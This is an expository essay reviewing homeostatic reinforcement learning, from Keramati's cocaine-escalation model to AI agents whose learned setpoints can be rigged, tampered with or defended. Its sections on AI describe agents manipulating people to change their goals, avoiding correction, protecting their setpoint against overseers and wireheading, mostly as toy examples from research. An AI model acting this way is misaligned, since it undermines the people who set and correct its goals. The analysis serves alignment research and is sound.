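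Suppose the setpoint is 100 and a dose adds 40. The agent waits until its level is 80, and the infusion takes it to 120. If the experimenter secretly cuts the dose to 5, the next infusion takes the level only to 85, and the agent needs about three more in quick succession to get back to 100. In the earlier models the level never falls below 100, so a weak dose lifts it to 105 and leaves no shortfall. Those models predict that the rat will move straight to a faster steady rate, without a burst.

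Keramati and colleagues gave 21 rats 1 mg of cocaine per infusion for an hour and then, without signaling the change, 0.125 mg per infusion for a second hour. The first two gaps between infusions after the change were significantly shorter than the gaps between the 10th and 20th infusions. All three earlier models had failed to predict this burst of infusions.

However, neither result shows that a setpoint moves. The first compares different rats, and the second depends on how the animal regulates within a two-hour session, so it would be the same with a fixed setpoint. The predictions that would test the slow rise had not been tested when the model was published.

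| Prediction | Status in 2017 | Tests movement of the setpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Rats with a lower critical dose have a higher maximum rate | Confirmed in 17 rats | No |
| A hidden cut in dose causes a burst of presses | Confirmed in 21 rats | No |
| Three hours a day preserves an escalated intake | Stated only | Yes |
| The setpoint has not fully recovered after five weeks of limited access | Stated only | Yes |
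| Intake returns to its escalated level in one session after extinction | Stated only | Yes |

Extinction here means that a rat stops pressing because the lever no longer delivers anything. In one experiment, escalated rats were injected with cocaine while the lever was disconnected. The injections set off bouts of pressing, which faded over about ten days. In the simulation, the agent has only learned that the lever doesn't work. Its setpoint is still well above 100, even though the decline in pressing could look like recovery. Once the lever works again, the agent relearns that pressing delivers cocaine in less than an hour and goes back to taking it at the escalated rate.

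In the model, a rat's first infusion of cocaine is rewarding only if the rat is already below its setpoint. Most laboratory rats will learn to take cocaine if the dose is high enough, so the model implies that most of them start with a deficit. Keramati and colleagues suggest that barren cages cause this deficit. They cite Rat Park, a 1981 experiment in which rats living in a large colony with plenty to do drank much less morphine than rats caged alone. That result is consistent with their suggestion, but also with the simpler explanation that rats with better things to do spend less time on drugs. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can so far measure the supposed deficit only by how much of the drug an animal takes.

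### What reward thresholds add

Measuring a rat's reward threshold partly fills this gap. Researchers implant an electrode in the rat's reward pathway and let the rat work for small pulses of current. The threshold is the weakest current it will work for, and a rise in it means the reward system has become less responsive. All the common drugs of abuse lower the threshold while they act, and withdrawal raises it.

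Koob describes an experiment that tracked these thresholds alongside cocaine intake. The thresholds rose from session to session in rats with six hours of access, but not in rats with one hour or in controls. The rise began before intake escalated and correlated strongly with the escalation. The thresholds did not return to normal before the next session, just as the simulated setpoint does not recover overnight. Rats with daily access to methamphetamine for six hours or heroin for 23 hours showed similar changes.

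This is better evidence for a slow change than either of Keramati and colleagues' own tests, because it doesn't depend on inferring the change from drug taking. The timing also makes it unlikely that escalation caused the whole rise. But the six-hour rats had more time with cocaine from the first day, so the extra exposure could have raised their thresholds and their intake through separate mechanisms.

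Results with nicotine are less consistent. Koob reports that thresholds and intake rose together in rats with extended access. In *Persistent Anhedonia After Intermittent Long-Access Nicotine Self-Administration in Rats*, rats had 23-hour sessions three times a week, and their intake fell over 21 sessions, even though withdrawal still raised their thresholds in the fifth and seventh weeks. A less responsive reward system evidently doesn't always lead an animal to take more of a drug.

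Even for cocaine, the thresholds don't show that the setpoint moved. Ahmed and Koob's 2005 model also has a reward setpoint. As Levy, Levy and colleagues (2013) explain in *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis*, the simulated rat takes cocaine according to the gap between its current reward threshold and a target threshold, which is the setpoint. A higher baseline threshold widens this gap without changing the setpoint. In Keramati and colleagues' terms, this is like lowering the drug-free level of h. An agent with a setpoint of 100 whose drug-free level has fallen to −100 needs as much cocaine as one with a setpoint of 200 and a drug-free level of 0.

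A sinking baseline explains the rising thresholds at least as well as a rising setpoint does. Levy and colleagues let both change over time in a simulated smoker, but their model has many adjustable parameters and they had no human measurements to check it against. A designer would need a different fix for each explanation, because freezing the setpoint would prevent the escalation that Keramati and colleagues describe but would not stop a baseline from sinking with use.

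### Wanting more without needing more

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed a rival theory of addiction. In their theory, repeated use makes the brain oversensitive to signs of the drug, such as the sight of a lever, so the animal wants the drug more even if it enjoys it less. They call the pull of these signs incentive salience. If they are right, intake could escalate without any change in the animal's setpoint.

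Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, studied 37 rats from a stock bred for genetic diversity. Over eight weeks, the rats had ten two-hour sessions and fifteen six-hour sessions, plus a few tests of how hard they would work for cocaine and whether they would risk a shock to get it. The experimenters also measured how far each rat ran after a fixed dose, once before the two-hour sessions began, once near the end of that series, and once near the end of the six-hour series.

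By the last of these tests, 22 rats ran less than they had at first, which the researchers counted as tolerance. Another 14 ran more, which they counted as sensitization. The two groups took similar amounts of cocaine throughout.

Behavior before each session was more informative. Cameras filmed the rats for the 15 minutes before the levers appeared, recording how much they moved and how often they put their noses where the cocaine lever would be. Ramborger and colleagues measured incentive salience by combining both into a score for the last three two-hour sessions before the second running test. The score correlated with later cocaine intake at 0.61 over the first five six-hour sessions and 0.59 over the next five. Over the last four sessions they analyzed, the correlation fell to 0.17 and was no longer statistically significant, because the less active rats had caught up in intake.

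The score therefore predicted how soon a rat would escalate but not how much it would eventually take. The study's title says that incentive salience "drives" escalation, a stronger claim than these correlations can support. A rat with a larger deficit would presumably also be more interested in the lever before a session. Ramborger and colleagues acknowledge that a shifting hedonic setpoint, along with habits and craving, may have contributed to the growing interest during the six-hour phase.

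The tolerance result is evidence against one version of the setpoint theory, in which the rats that become most tolerant, as judged by their running, escalate the most. Keramati and colleagues' model doesn't predict this, since its setpoint governs how much cocaine an agent takes, not how far it runs. Koob had already noted in 2013 that changes in running seem to occur independently of escalation. Ramborger and colleagues did not measure reward thresholds, which would have been a more direct test.

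Two other findings fit the model less well. Intake rose even during the two-hour sessions, which are shorter than the model's critical three hours. Some of that increase may come from rats learning to use the lever, which Keramati and colleagues' simulated agents had already done. It is harder to explain why, during the six-hour phase, rats showed more interest in the lever after two or three days without cocaine than after a single night. In the model, a longer break lowers the setpoint and shrinks the deficit, so their interest should have fallen.

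Keramati and colleagues mention evidence that over days or weeks of abstinence, rats' cocaine intake falls while their craving grows. If so, craving and the defended level are separate quantities, and a full account of addiction probably needs both. A moving setpoint remains possible, but the study gives good reason to doubt that it alone explains why rats seek cocaine.

### From rats to artificial agents

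Keramati and colleagues' simulated rats are artificial agents, so the simulations tell us something about homeostatic learners even if real rats work differently. They show that such a learner can escalate if each success raises its setpoint faster than the setpoint recovers and its reward doesn't account for that rise. The agent doesn't have to want a higher setpoint or even know that it has one.

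The session-length threshold would carry over too. In the simplified version, the setpoint climbs whenever

share of time with access > fall rate / (rise rate + fall rate)

If the setpoint rises seven times as fast as it falls, the threshold is one eighth of the time, or three hours a day. An assistant's setpoint for users' approval might likewise rise a little with each compliment and sink slowly in between. If its developers test it for an hour a day, the setpoint may recover every night and look stable, but the same assistant could escalate once it runs around the clock. Developers would need to test it for as long each day as they intend to use it. They would also need to record the setpoint itself, because an agent can stop seeking something, as the rats did during extinction, while its setpoint remains high.

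Other parts of the explanation are specific to cocaine. Cocaine acts directly on the variable the brain regulates, whereas a meal normally relieves a real shortage. The drug also wears off, so the animal has to keep replacing it, and a higher setpoint means a permanently higher intake. Coins don't wear off, so an agent whose setpoint for coins rose from 100 to 200 would need only 100 more, and would keep collecting only if the setpoint kept rising.

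The upward direction is also specific to the theory of how a brain adapts to cocaine. A designer can write an update rule in which success doesn't raise the setpoint, or keep the setpoint fixed. But if an artificial agent's setpoint does rise with success, it has no upper limit like the 200 that eventually stopped the simulated rats unless someone sets one.

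## Agents that can influence what their setpoint becomes

The setpoint of Keramati and colleagues' simulated rats rose because they took cocaine, not because they were trying to raise it. An agent that can predict how its actions will change its setpoint may choose actions in order to change it.

Suppose a heating system can warm a house to at most 19 degrees, and each hour it receives a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the temperature and its setpoint. The lowest penalty it can achieve is 9 an hour with a setpoint of 22, and zero with a setpoint of 18. Suppose it can also get the residents to ask for 18 by sending them warnings about overheated rooms, which adds a one-time penalty of 100. The lower setpoint would make up for that within 12 hours, but whether the system sends the warnings depends on how far ahead it plans. With an hourly discount factor of 0.9, the penalties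 it would avoid add up to 9/(1 − 0.9), or 90, so it would not send them. With a discount factor of 0.99, they add up to 900, so it would.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) states that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. A designer can therefore remove the agent's incentive to change its setpoint by making the setpoint depend on something the agent can't affect, or by having the agent judge its plans in a way that gives it no credit for changing the setpoint.

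### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that pursue a goal while still learning what it is. Its running example is a child who chooses a career by asking one parent and treating the answer as final. The child earns a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor", because that goal is harder to achieve. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who maximizes reward will ask the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer and has in effect picked the career by picking the parent.

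Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy changes the expected reward function, which is the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might end up with. They call it uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not alter. If the parents always agree, and the child doesn't know what they agree on, the process is uninfluenceable because asking either parent reveals the same fact.

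The heating system faces the same choice if one resident would say 18 and the other 22, and it accepts the first answer it gets. It asks the resident who prefers 18, because the other answer would leave it 3 degrees short. With a squared drive, the expected drive at temperature h is

E[(h − s)²] = h² − 2h·E[s] + E[s²]

so the process is unriggable if nothing the agent does can change the average of the setpoint it will learn, or the average of its square. Here the choice of resident changes the average from 18 to 22.

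An agent can earn more reward from a setpoint that is harder to reach. Under old-setpoint scoring, the agent loses no reward when an answer raises the setpoint, and it then earns reward for relieving the new need. Starting from 17 degrees, it would earn 1 for reaching a setpoint of 18, but 16 (25 − 9) for reaching 19 when the setpoint is 22. It would therefore ask the resident who prefers 22.

A riggable process can also give the agent a reason not to ask. Suppose both residents would say 22, and the system treats 18 and 22 as equally likely until it asks. At 19 degrees, its average drive is (1 + 9)/2, or 5. Asking would raise it to 9. The system therefore keeps its drive lower by never asking, even if it can predict the answer perfectly.

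Rigging can make an agent accept a loss that none of its possible goals would justify. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, although asking the father would be better for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that any riggable process would lead an agent to accept one if its reward functions were replaced with suitable others.

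### Manipulation that leaves the average alone

An unriggable learning process can still be influenced. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child has the same even chance of each career whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career, so the process is not uninfluenceable. The child can't tell in advance which career its choice will lead to.

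In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, the agent can exploit this gap in a game of chess. A coin flip decides whether it plays white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded when its opponent wins, and it can lose on purpose much more easily than it can win.

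A setpoint can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a coin flip assigns a climate controller either to a room at 10 degrees that should be at 20, or to a room at 20 degrees that should be at 10. If the controller can swap the two setpoints before the flip, its room will always be at the right temperature and it will never have to do anything. The swap leaves the average setpoint at 15.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues proved a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same expected reward function after every possible history. A reward-maximizing agent's choices depend only on the expected reward function, so the two processes lead to the same optimal behavior.

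This equivalence is less reassuring than it sounds, because the facts on which the second process depends can be absurd. Armstrong and colleagues construct one for the child with the independent parents. The same construction for two independent residents gives these setpoints:

| What the residents would say | Setpoint in the equivalent process |
|---|---|
| Both 18 | 16 |
| One 18, one 22 | 20 |
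| Both 22 | 24 |

After hearing "18" from one resident, the system considers 16 and 20 equally likely, so it still aims for 18. The mathematics works, but the system treats 16 as the right temperature for two people who both want 18. Checking that a process is unriggable therefore doesn't, alone, show that the agent is learning anything useful.

### What the setpoint would have been

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy makes any learning process uninfluenceable. They illustrate it with an agent told to maximize a reward written in an envelope. If the goal is the reward that someone wrote an hour ago, the agent can't change it. If the goal is whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, the agent can write its own. The remedy is to make the goal what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, which the agent can't change by writing in the envelope.

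In general, the designer picks a default policy, and the agent pursues the goal that the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. For example, a heating system might aim for the temperature the residents would have requested if it had never sent them warnings.

They tested the idea in a small grid with money one square north of the starting point, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. The money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracted 0.1. The ordinary agent gave each career equal weight until it asked a parent. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk to the mother, so its goal was whichever career she would name if asked. The table gives the value of the policy each agent learned.

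| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Value by its own measure | Value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
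| The same as each other, equally likely either way | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The ordinary agent's failures are real. The second row shows the worst one, because the agent scores well on its own measure by not finding out what its goal is. The counterfactual agent's success is partly built in, because the experimenters defined the mother's answer as correct and then gave the agent a default policy of asking her. If the default had been to ask the father, the agent would have obeyed the wrong parent whenever the two disagreed.

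However, Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. Suppose the residents move a baby's cot into the living room because the heating system keeps that room warm. Without the system, they would have put the cot elsewhere and asked for a cooler living room, so the system aims for the cooler temperature even though the baby now sleeps there. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Uninfluenceable learning therefore requires the designer to settle a great deal in advance, but a main reason for learning the setpoint was that the designer couldn't do that.

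Everitt and colleagues describe another uninfluenceable design, in which the agent treats the right goal as a fixed but unknown fact and everything people tell it as evidence about that goal. If the agent has spent a week warning residents about warm rooms and they then ask for 18 degrees, it should discount their request. Under certain assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. This is mostly desirable, though it could lead the agent to interrogate people. The design's weak point is that the designer has to supply the agent's model of how people's answers relate to what they want. If that model leaves out persuasion, the agent will take the residents' request at face value.

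### An agent that learns to prefer its own past

Those agents learn their goals from other people. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that learn which states to seek from their own experience. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a statistical model of the states it has been in during the current episode, and its reward for a new state is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. If the model is a separate bell curve for each measured quantity, the reward, apart from a constant, is

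r = −Σᵢ [ log σᵢ + (hᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) ]

Here hᵢ is the current value of quantity i, μᵢ is its average so far, and σᵢ is its typical spread. The first term gives the agent more reward the less its past has varied. The second term is a squared drive whose setpoint is the average of the agent's past.

The policy receives the averages, the spreads and the number of steps taken as inputs, so the agent can learn to account for its effect on them. An unfamiliar state earns little reward at first, but visiting it adds it to the averages and spreads, which makes it less surprising. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that builds a shelter in changeable weather. The inside of the shelter is unfamiliar at first, but unlike the weather, it stays the same. Early choices affect the averages most, because the eleventh state moves the average by an eleventh of the gap between them, while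 the five-hundredth moves it by only a five-hundredth.

This process is thoroughly riggable by Armstrong and colleagues' definition, since the setpoint depends entirely on the agent's own history. The agents still learned useful behavior in worlds full of disruption. In a small version of Tetris, SMiRL learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. In two scenarios from the video game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to fall less often when sliding toward a cliff, standing on a moving treadmill, or being hit by boxes on a narrow pedestal. Novelty-seeking agents got worse at Tetris and Doom as training went on, and made the humanoid jump off the cliff.

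These results depend on the environment. Berseth and colleagues chose environments where unexpected things happen even if the agent does nothing, so that staying in a familiar state takes skill. In a stable environment, the agent can minimize surprise by staying where it is. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) put a surprise-minimizing agent in a maze where nothing else moved, and it learned to stand still.

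Even in the eventful worlds, the learned setpoint did not include staying alive. In Doom, the agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible because that returned them to a familiar starting scene. In Tetris, they could lose quickly by stacking every piece in one tower. To get the agents to learn to cope with the game, Berseth and colleagues had to make the Doom agent invulnerable and let the Tetris episode continue on a cleared board after a loss. The good results therefore show what the objective can achieve once the designer has removed the easiest way to satisfy it.

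Berseth and colleagues reset the agent's model of its past at the start of every episode. In Tetris and Doom, episodes lasted 500 steps, so an unhelpful setpoint could last no longer, though the policy's learned habits carried over. The agents that Sajid and colleagues studied kept their preferences from one episode to the next, and some ended up staring at walls. The two designs differ in too many ways to attribute the different outcomes to the reset alone. Berseth and colleagues did not test a model that accumulates over a whole lifetime, and describe minimizing surprise over such long periods as an unsolved challenge.

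A designer can also put states in the agent's memory before it starts. When Berseth and colleagues began an episode of Tetris with a picture of a checkerboard in memory, the agent arranged its pieces to resemble it. In a walking task, they supplied eight recorded walks of 256 steps each, and the humanoid learned faster and fell less. This gives the designer some control over the setpoint, but that control weakens as the agent adds its own states to the average. Once the agent has taken as many steps as there were supplied states, those states make up only half of the average.

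Hugessen and colleagues tried to cure the standing still by letting the agent choose between minimizing and maximizing surprise. Before each episode, a simple learning rule picks one of the two, favoring whichever has moved the unpredictability of the agent's experience further from that of an agent acting at random:

score = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the states the agent visits. In the maze, the agent learned to maximize surprise and found the exit. In Tetris, it learned to minimize surprise and survived. On a large map with moving butterflies, it minimized surprise by catching more than half of them.

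On a small map, the same agent learned to maximize surprise by avoiding the butterflies it was supposed to catch. Random movement already caught most of them, so avoiding them changed the outcome at least as much as catching them did. The rule selects the goal that the agent can do most about, which is not always the useful one. In several other games, including *Space Invaders*, controlling surprise had little connection with the score.

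The standard of success in *Active inference* (2019) would not detect such a mistake, because an agent meets it by learning and maintaining a consistent set of behaviors, even if its learned preferences conflict with the reward its environment offers. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) examines how an agent's preferences affect its behavior in a grid world, but leaves progressively learned preferences to future work.

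### When people's preferences change

A setpoint learned from people raises a further problem, because the agent may change what those people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose way of evaluating outcomes can shift, partly in response to what an AI system does. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later showing at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after the second showing and positive from the third onward.

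Carroll and colleagues proved a general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If a system can get a higher long-run average reward with the change than without it, and plans far enough ahead, it will always cause the change. The heating system with a discount factor of 0.99 is an example.

A shorter planning horizon discourages only influence that takes time to increase the agent's reward. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and reduces users' trust later, so a recommender that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. No single planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

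Carroll and colleagues then compared eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. Restated for setpoints, they are:

| Judge each step by | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The setpoint at that moment | The agent gains by making the setpoint easier to satisfy |
| The final setpoint | Earlier objections don't count at all |
| The initial setpoint | The agent may prevent or ignore legitimate changes |
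| The setpoints that would have arisen without the agent | The agent can't help people improve on them |
| The setpoint at that moment, with any influence on it forbidden | Often only inaction is allowed |
| The setpoint at that moment, looking one step ahead | Influence that pays at once remains |
| A setpoint the designer declares correct | The designer has to know it |
| Every setpoint that could arise, all of which must prefer the plan to inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

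They say the usual way of training language models on human comparisons is similar to the second rule, because people judge an answer after reading it, so a flattering or misleading answer can get a higher rating by influencing them.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every rule either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their examples are small and invented, so they prove that each rule can fail but don't measure how often. The seventh rule can work for needs that have a medical standard, such as body temperature, but not for tastes, such as how warm a healthy adult likes the living room.

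### Judging plans by the current setpoint

Everitt and colleagues analyze a different approach, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores the whole outcome with its current goal, even if it expects that goal to change. A heating system with a setpoint of 22 then gains nothing by persuading the residents to lower it to 18, because it would still score the resulting temperatures against 22.

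An agent that scores the future against its current setpoint can have a reason to protect that setpoint. Suppose the house is at 22 degrees and the residents are about to lower the setpoint to 18 for ten hours. The house cools by one degree an hour until it reaches 18. If the penalty is the squared difference from 22 at the end of each hour, the change adds 1 + 4 + 9 + 7 × 16, or 126. An agent that foresees this will accept up to 126 in other penalties to stop the residents from reaching the dial.

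The agent no longer has an incentive to interfere if it plans as though it will keep pursuing its current setpoint whatever happens to the dial. It then predicts ten hours at 22 degrees and a penalty of zero, which interfering can't improve. When the setpoint changes, the agent starts planning with the new one.

Everitt and colleagues compare three agents in a grid where the agent should collect diamonds but is initially rewarded for collecting rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward, and stepping on certain tiles lets the agent change it. An ordinary reward maximizer changes the reward to count both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that judges plans by its current reward and foresees the correction avoids the user and collects rocks. If it instead ignores future changes to its reward, it lets the correction happen and collects diamonds.

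These results are derived for ideal agents and assume, among other things, that the goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. A thermostat that displays its setpoint may violate this assumption, because residents who see "22" might open a window. The type of learning algorithm may also matter. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting optimally from now on, may naturally ignore future changes, whereas some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may take them into account. A designer could therefore end up with a self-protective agent without having chosen one.

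Ignoring future changes also has drawbacks. If the residents always raise the setpoint at six in the evening, the system won't start warming the house at five. It also won't protect its setpoint from accidents. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining designs, so that the agent anticipates what it will learn about people's wishes but ignores possible changes to the learning process itself. People could then still replace that process if it went wrong.

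### Whether changeable setpoints make correction easier

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas argues that homeostatic agents are naturally easy to correct. They expect their setpoints to change, so they have little reason to plan far ahead. Once they are satisfied, they have no strong incentive to prevent new goals. When a person changes a setpoint, they do a limited amount of work to reach the new one.

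Whether this holds depends on how the agent judges the change. For the ten hours after the residents turn the dial from 22 to 18, the results are:

| How the agent plans | Expected cost of the correction | Does it gain from an easier setpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each hour by that hour's setpoint | 14 | Yes |
| Scores every hour by the current setpoint and foresees the change | 126 | No |
| Scores every hour by the current setpoint and ignores the change | 0 | No |

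Pihlakas's argument works best for the agent in the first row. This agent's penalty of 14 is the sum of 9, 4 and 1 for the first three of the four hours the house takes to cool, and it doesn't grow however long the new setpoint lasts. But this agent also has the most to gain from rigging. It would resist a correction to a setpoint it couldn't reach, and welcome or even encourage one that made its work easier.

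The agent in the second row resists the correction because it expects it. Its drive is zero beforehand, but being satisfied doesn't reduce its resistance, because it is trying to prevent the drive it would have in the later hours. Squaring the drive makes the agent resist large corrections much more than small ones. Over the ten hours, it would lose 10 if its setpoint were lowered by one degree and 126 if it were lowered by four. It would therefore defend a badly wrong setpoint most strongly.

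The agent in the third row is easy to correct because it ignores the change, which is the opposite of Pihlakas's explanation. A short planning horizon would also reduce resistance, but a designer can give any agent a short horizon, homeostatic or not. Pihlakas also suggests adding an objective to be agreeable and avoid harming operators. That could work if the objective outweighed the 126, but then this objective, rather than homeostasis in general, would make the agent correctable. Pihlakas acknowledges that the details still need to be worked out and tested, and says that agents should neither resist changes to their setpoints nor cause them.

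*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* notes that hunger and fullness change what an animal pursues many times a day, and that animals rarely fight these changes. Some changes take effect without retraining. Animals that had always disliked very salty water sought it out when researchers first deprived them of salt. The essay concludes from this evidence that a simple control system can redirect a capable learner without provoking resistance.

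Hunger shows that goals can change quickly without disrupting behavior. It is weaker evidence about correcting a setpoint, because the body can defend the same energy level while hunger changes its internal state and the importance of food. Animals also have little direct access to the systems that control their appetites. The essay notes that people sometimes get around these systems, as in bulimia, and that many would probably remove the loops that make pleasure fade if they could.

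## Agents that relieve the signal instead of the need

An agent that can't change its setpoint may still be able to make its needs look satisfied by tampering, which means directly changing its internal state, or the reading of that state, without meeting the underlying need. Tampering is also called wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of looking for food. Reward can also fail to match need without any tampering, because an animal has to judge a meal before digesting it.

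### Reward based on an estimate

The homeostatic reward for a meal should depend on how much the meal nourishes the animal. Digestion takes time, though, and the dopamine neurons that signal reward respond to food at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate the nourishment. If K is what a meal really adds to the internal state and K̂ is the estimate, then

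reward = D(h) − D(h + K̂)

next internal state = h + K

They use this to explain a 1969 experiment by McFarland. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water by mouth. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouths of one group and straight into the stomachs of the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and slowed down as their thirst eased. The second group never adopted it, even though water in the stomach relieves thirst just as well. When animals got some of their water by each route, they stopped pecking after the same total amount, whatever the split. The animals had to taste the water to find it rewarding, although their thirst depended only on how much they had received.

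The estimate can also be too high. Animals seek saccharin, which tastes nourishing but contains no calories. Keramati and Gutkin point out that their theorem, which links more reward to less deviation, holds only if the estimate is unbiased.

A biased estimate also breaks the telescoping bound, because the drive the agent expects at the end of one step is no longer the drive it has at the start of the next. Suppose an agent's drive is the squared distance between its internal state, 0, and its setpoint, 1, and a sweetener tastes like half a unit of food but contains none. Each sip earns 1 − 0.25, or 0.75, and leaves the internal state at 0, so the next sip earns 0.75 again. Real food would earn a total of 1, so an agent that maximizes this reward will keep drinking the sweetener until it starves.

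Learning can fix this if the agent notices it is still hungry and lowers its estimate of how nourishing the food is. Keramati and Gutkin mention that animals can update such estimates to match a food's true nutritional value. But the correction requires an accurate reading of the internal state, so it won't help an agent that can tamper with that reading.

The bonus T added to the reward for very tasty food has a similar flaw. It acts like a higher setpoint, and is also equivalent to the agent underestimating its own energy by T/(2K), so the agent acts hungrier than it is. Simulated agents preferred a tasty food to a plain one with the same nutritional content. The error grows as K shrinks, so it should be largest for food that is delicious but not very nourishing. The bound on total reward also no longer holds, because nothing later cancels the bonus. After n meals the undiscounted total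 is D₀ − D_T + nT, which grows for as long as the agent eats.

### An action that resets the needs

The telescoping bound still holds when an agent resets its own internal state. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer tested whether the bound is enough to keep such an agent on task.

The agents acted in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The first task, DoorKey, gave an agent up to 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The second, KeyCorridor, gave it up to 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The task reward for success ranged from nearly 1 for finishing quickly to 0.1 for finishing on the last allowed step.

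The agents also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 with a setpoint of 0. It started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step. A new view lowered the first need by 0.1, while picking up the key or unlocking the door brought the corresponding need to zero. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 0.75. By the telescoping bound, no agent could collect more homeostatic reward than that in an episode. The needs were also useful hints about how to solve the task, which required exploring, getting a key and opening a door.

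MiniGrid has an action called "done" that normally does nothing in these tasks. In some runs, Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero. Taking that action on the first step gave the agent the full 0.75 reward without bringing it any closer to the goal.

The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that scores each action by how much better or worse it turned out than expected, then makes actions with positive scores more likely. Metoyer trained some of the agents with advantage normalization, which rescales these scores within each small batch of experience. Each run lasted two million steps and counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training.

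| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, agents with the reset action solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

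### Solving the task was still the best policy

The agents would have earned more by resetting their needs and then solving the task than by resetting alone. An agent that never solves the task earns no task reward, so its total is at most 0.75, however often it resets its needs. On a typical DoorKey layout, the shortest solution takes 17 steps. An agent that presses reset first and then takes that route earns 0.75 immediately and about 0.82, after discounting, for reaching the goal. Its total is roughly 1.57, minus a little for the needs that grow back on the way.

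Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task. In every setting that included the reset action, the best solving path returned at least 1.462 on every layout. These paths included one or two resets before the task was finished. On a smaller grid, where Metoyer could compute the best policy exactly, that policy used the reset action, but the action added only 0.012 to the best possible return at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one.

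When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents on the same layouts, their typical total reward was between 0.694 and 0.723, almost all of it from resetting their needs. They collected over 90% of the available homeostatic reward but less than half the total they would have earned by following a path that solved the task.

Metoyer ran this check after the experiments and assumed that the agent could see the whole layout. The real agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch in front of them, and Metoyer didn't work out the best policy for that limited view. Still, agents with the same view and no reset action usually learned to solve the task, so the limited view alone can't explain the failure.

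### What the agents learned instead

A reward function ranks every possible policy, but a learner doesn't see that ranking. The learner starts by acting almost at random and moves toward whatever did slightly better in its recent experience, so it can settle on a policy far worse than the optimal one. The telescoping bound limits how much reward a policy can earn. Here it shows that abandoning the task was a bad choice, but not that a learner will find a better one.

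The agents with the reset action never got far from random behavior. Entropy, a measure of randomness, reaches its maximum of 1.946 when an agent chooses equally among seven actions. In the four DoorKey settings, the typical entropy at the end of training was between 1.84 and 1.94. The agents pressed reset on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when needs grew quickly, compared with 14% for a random agent, so they weren't pressing it obsessively. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

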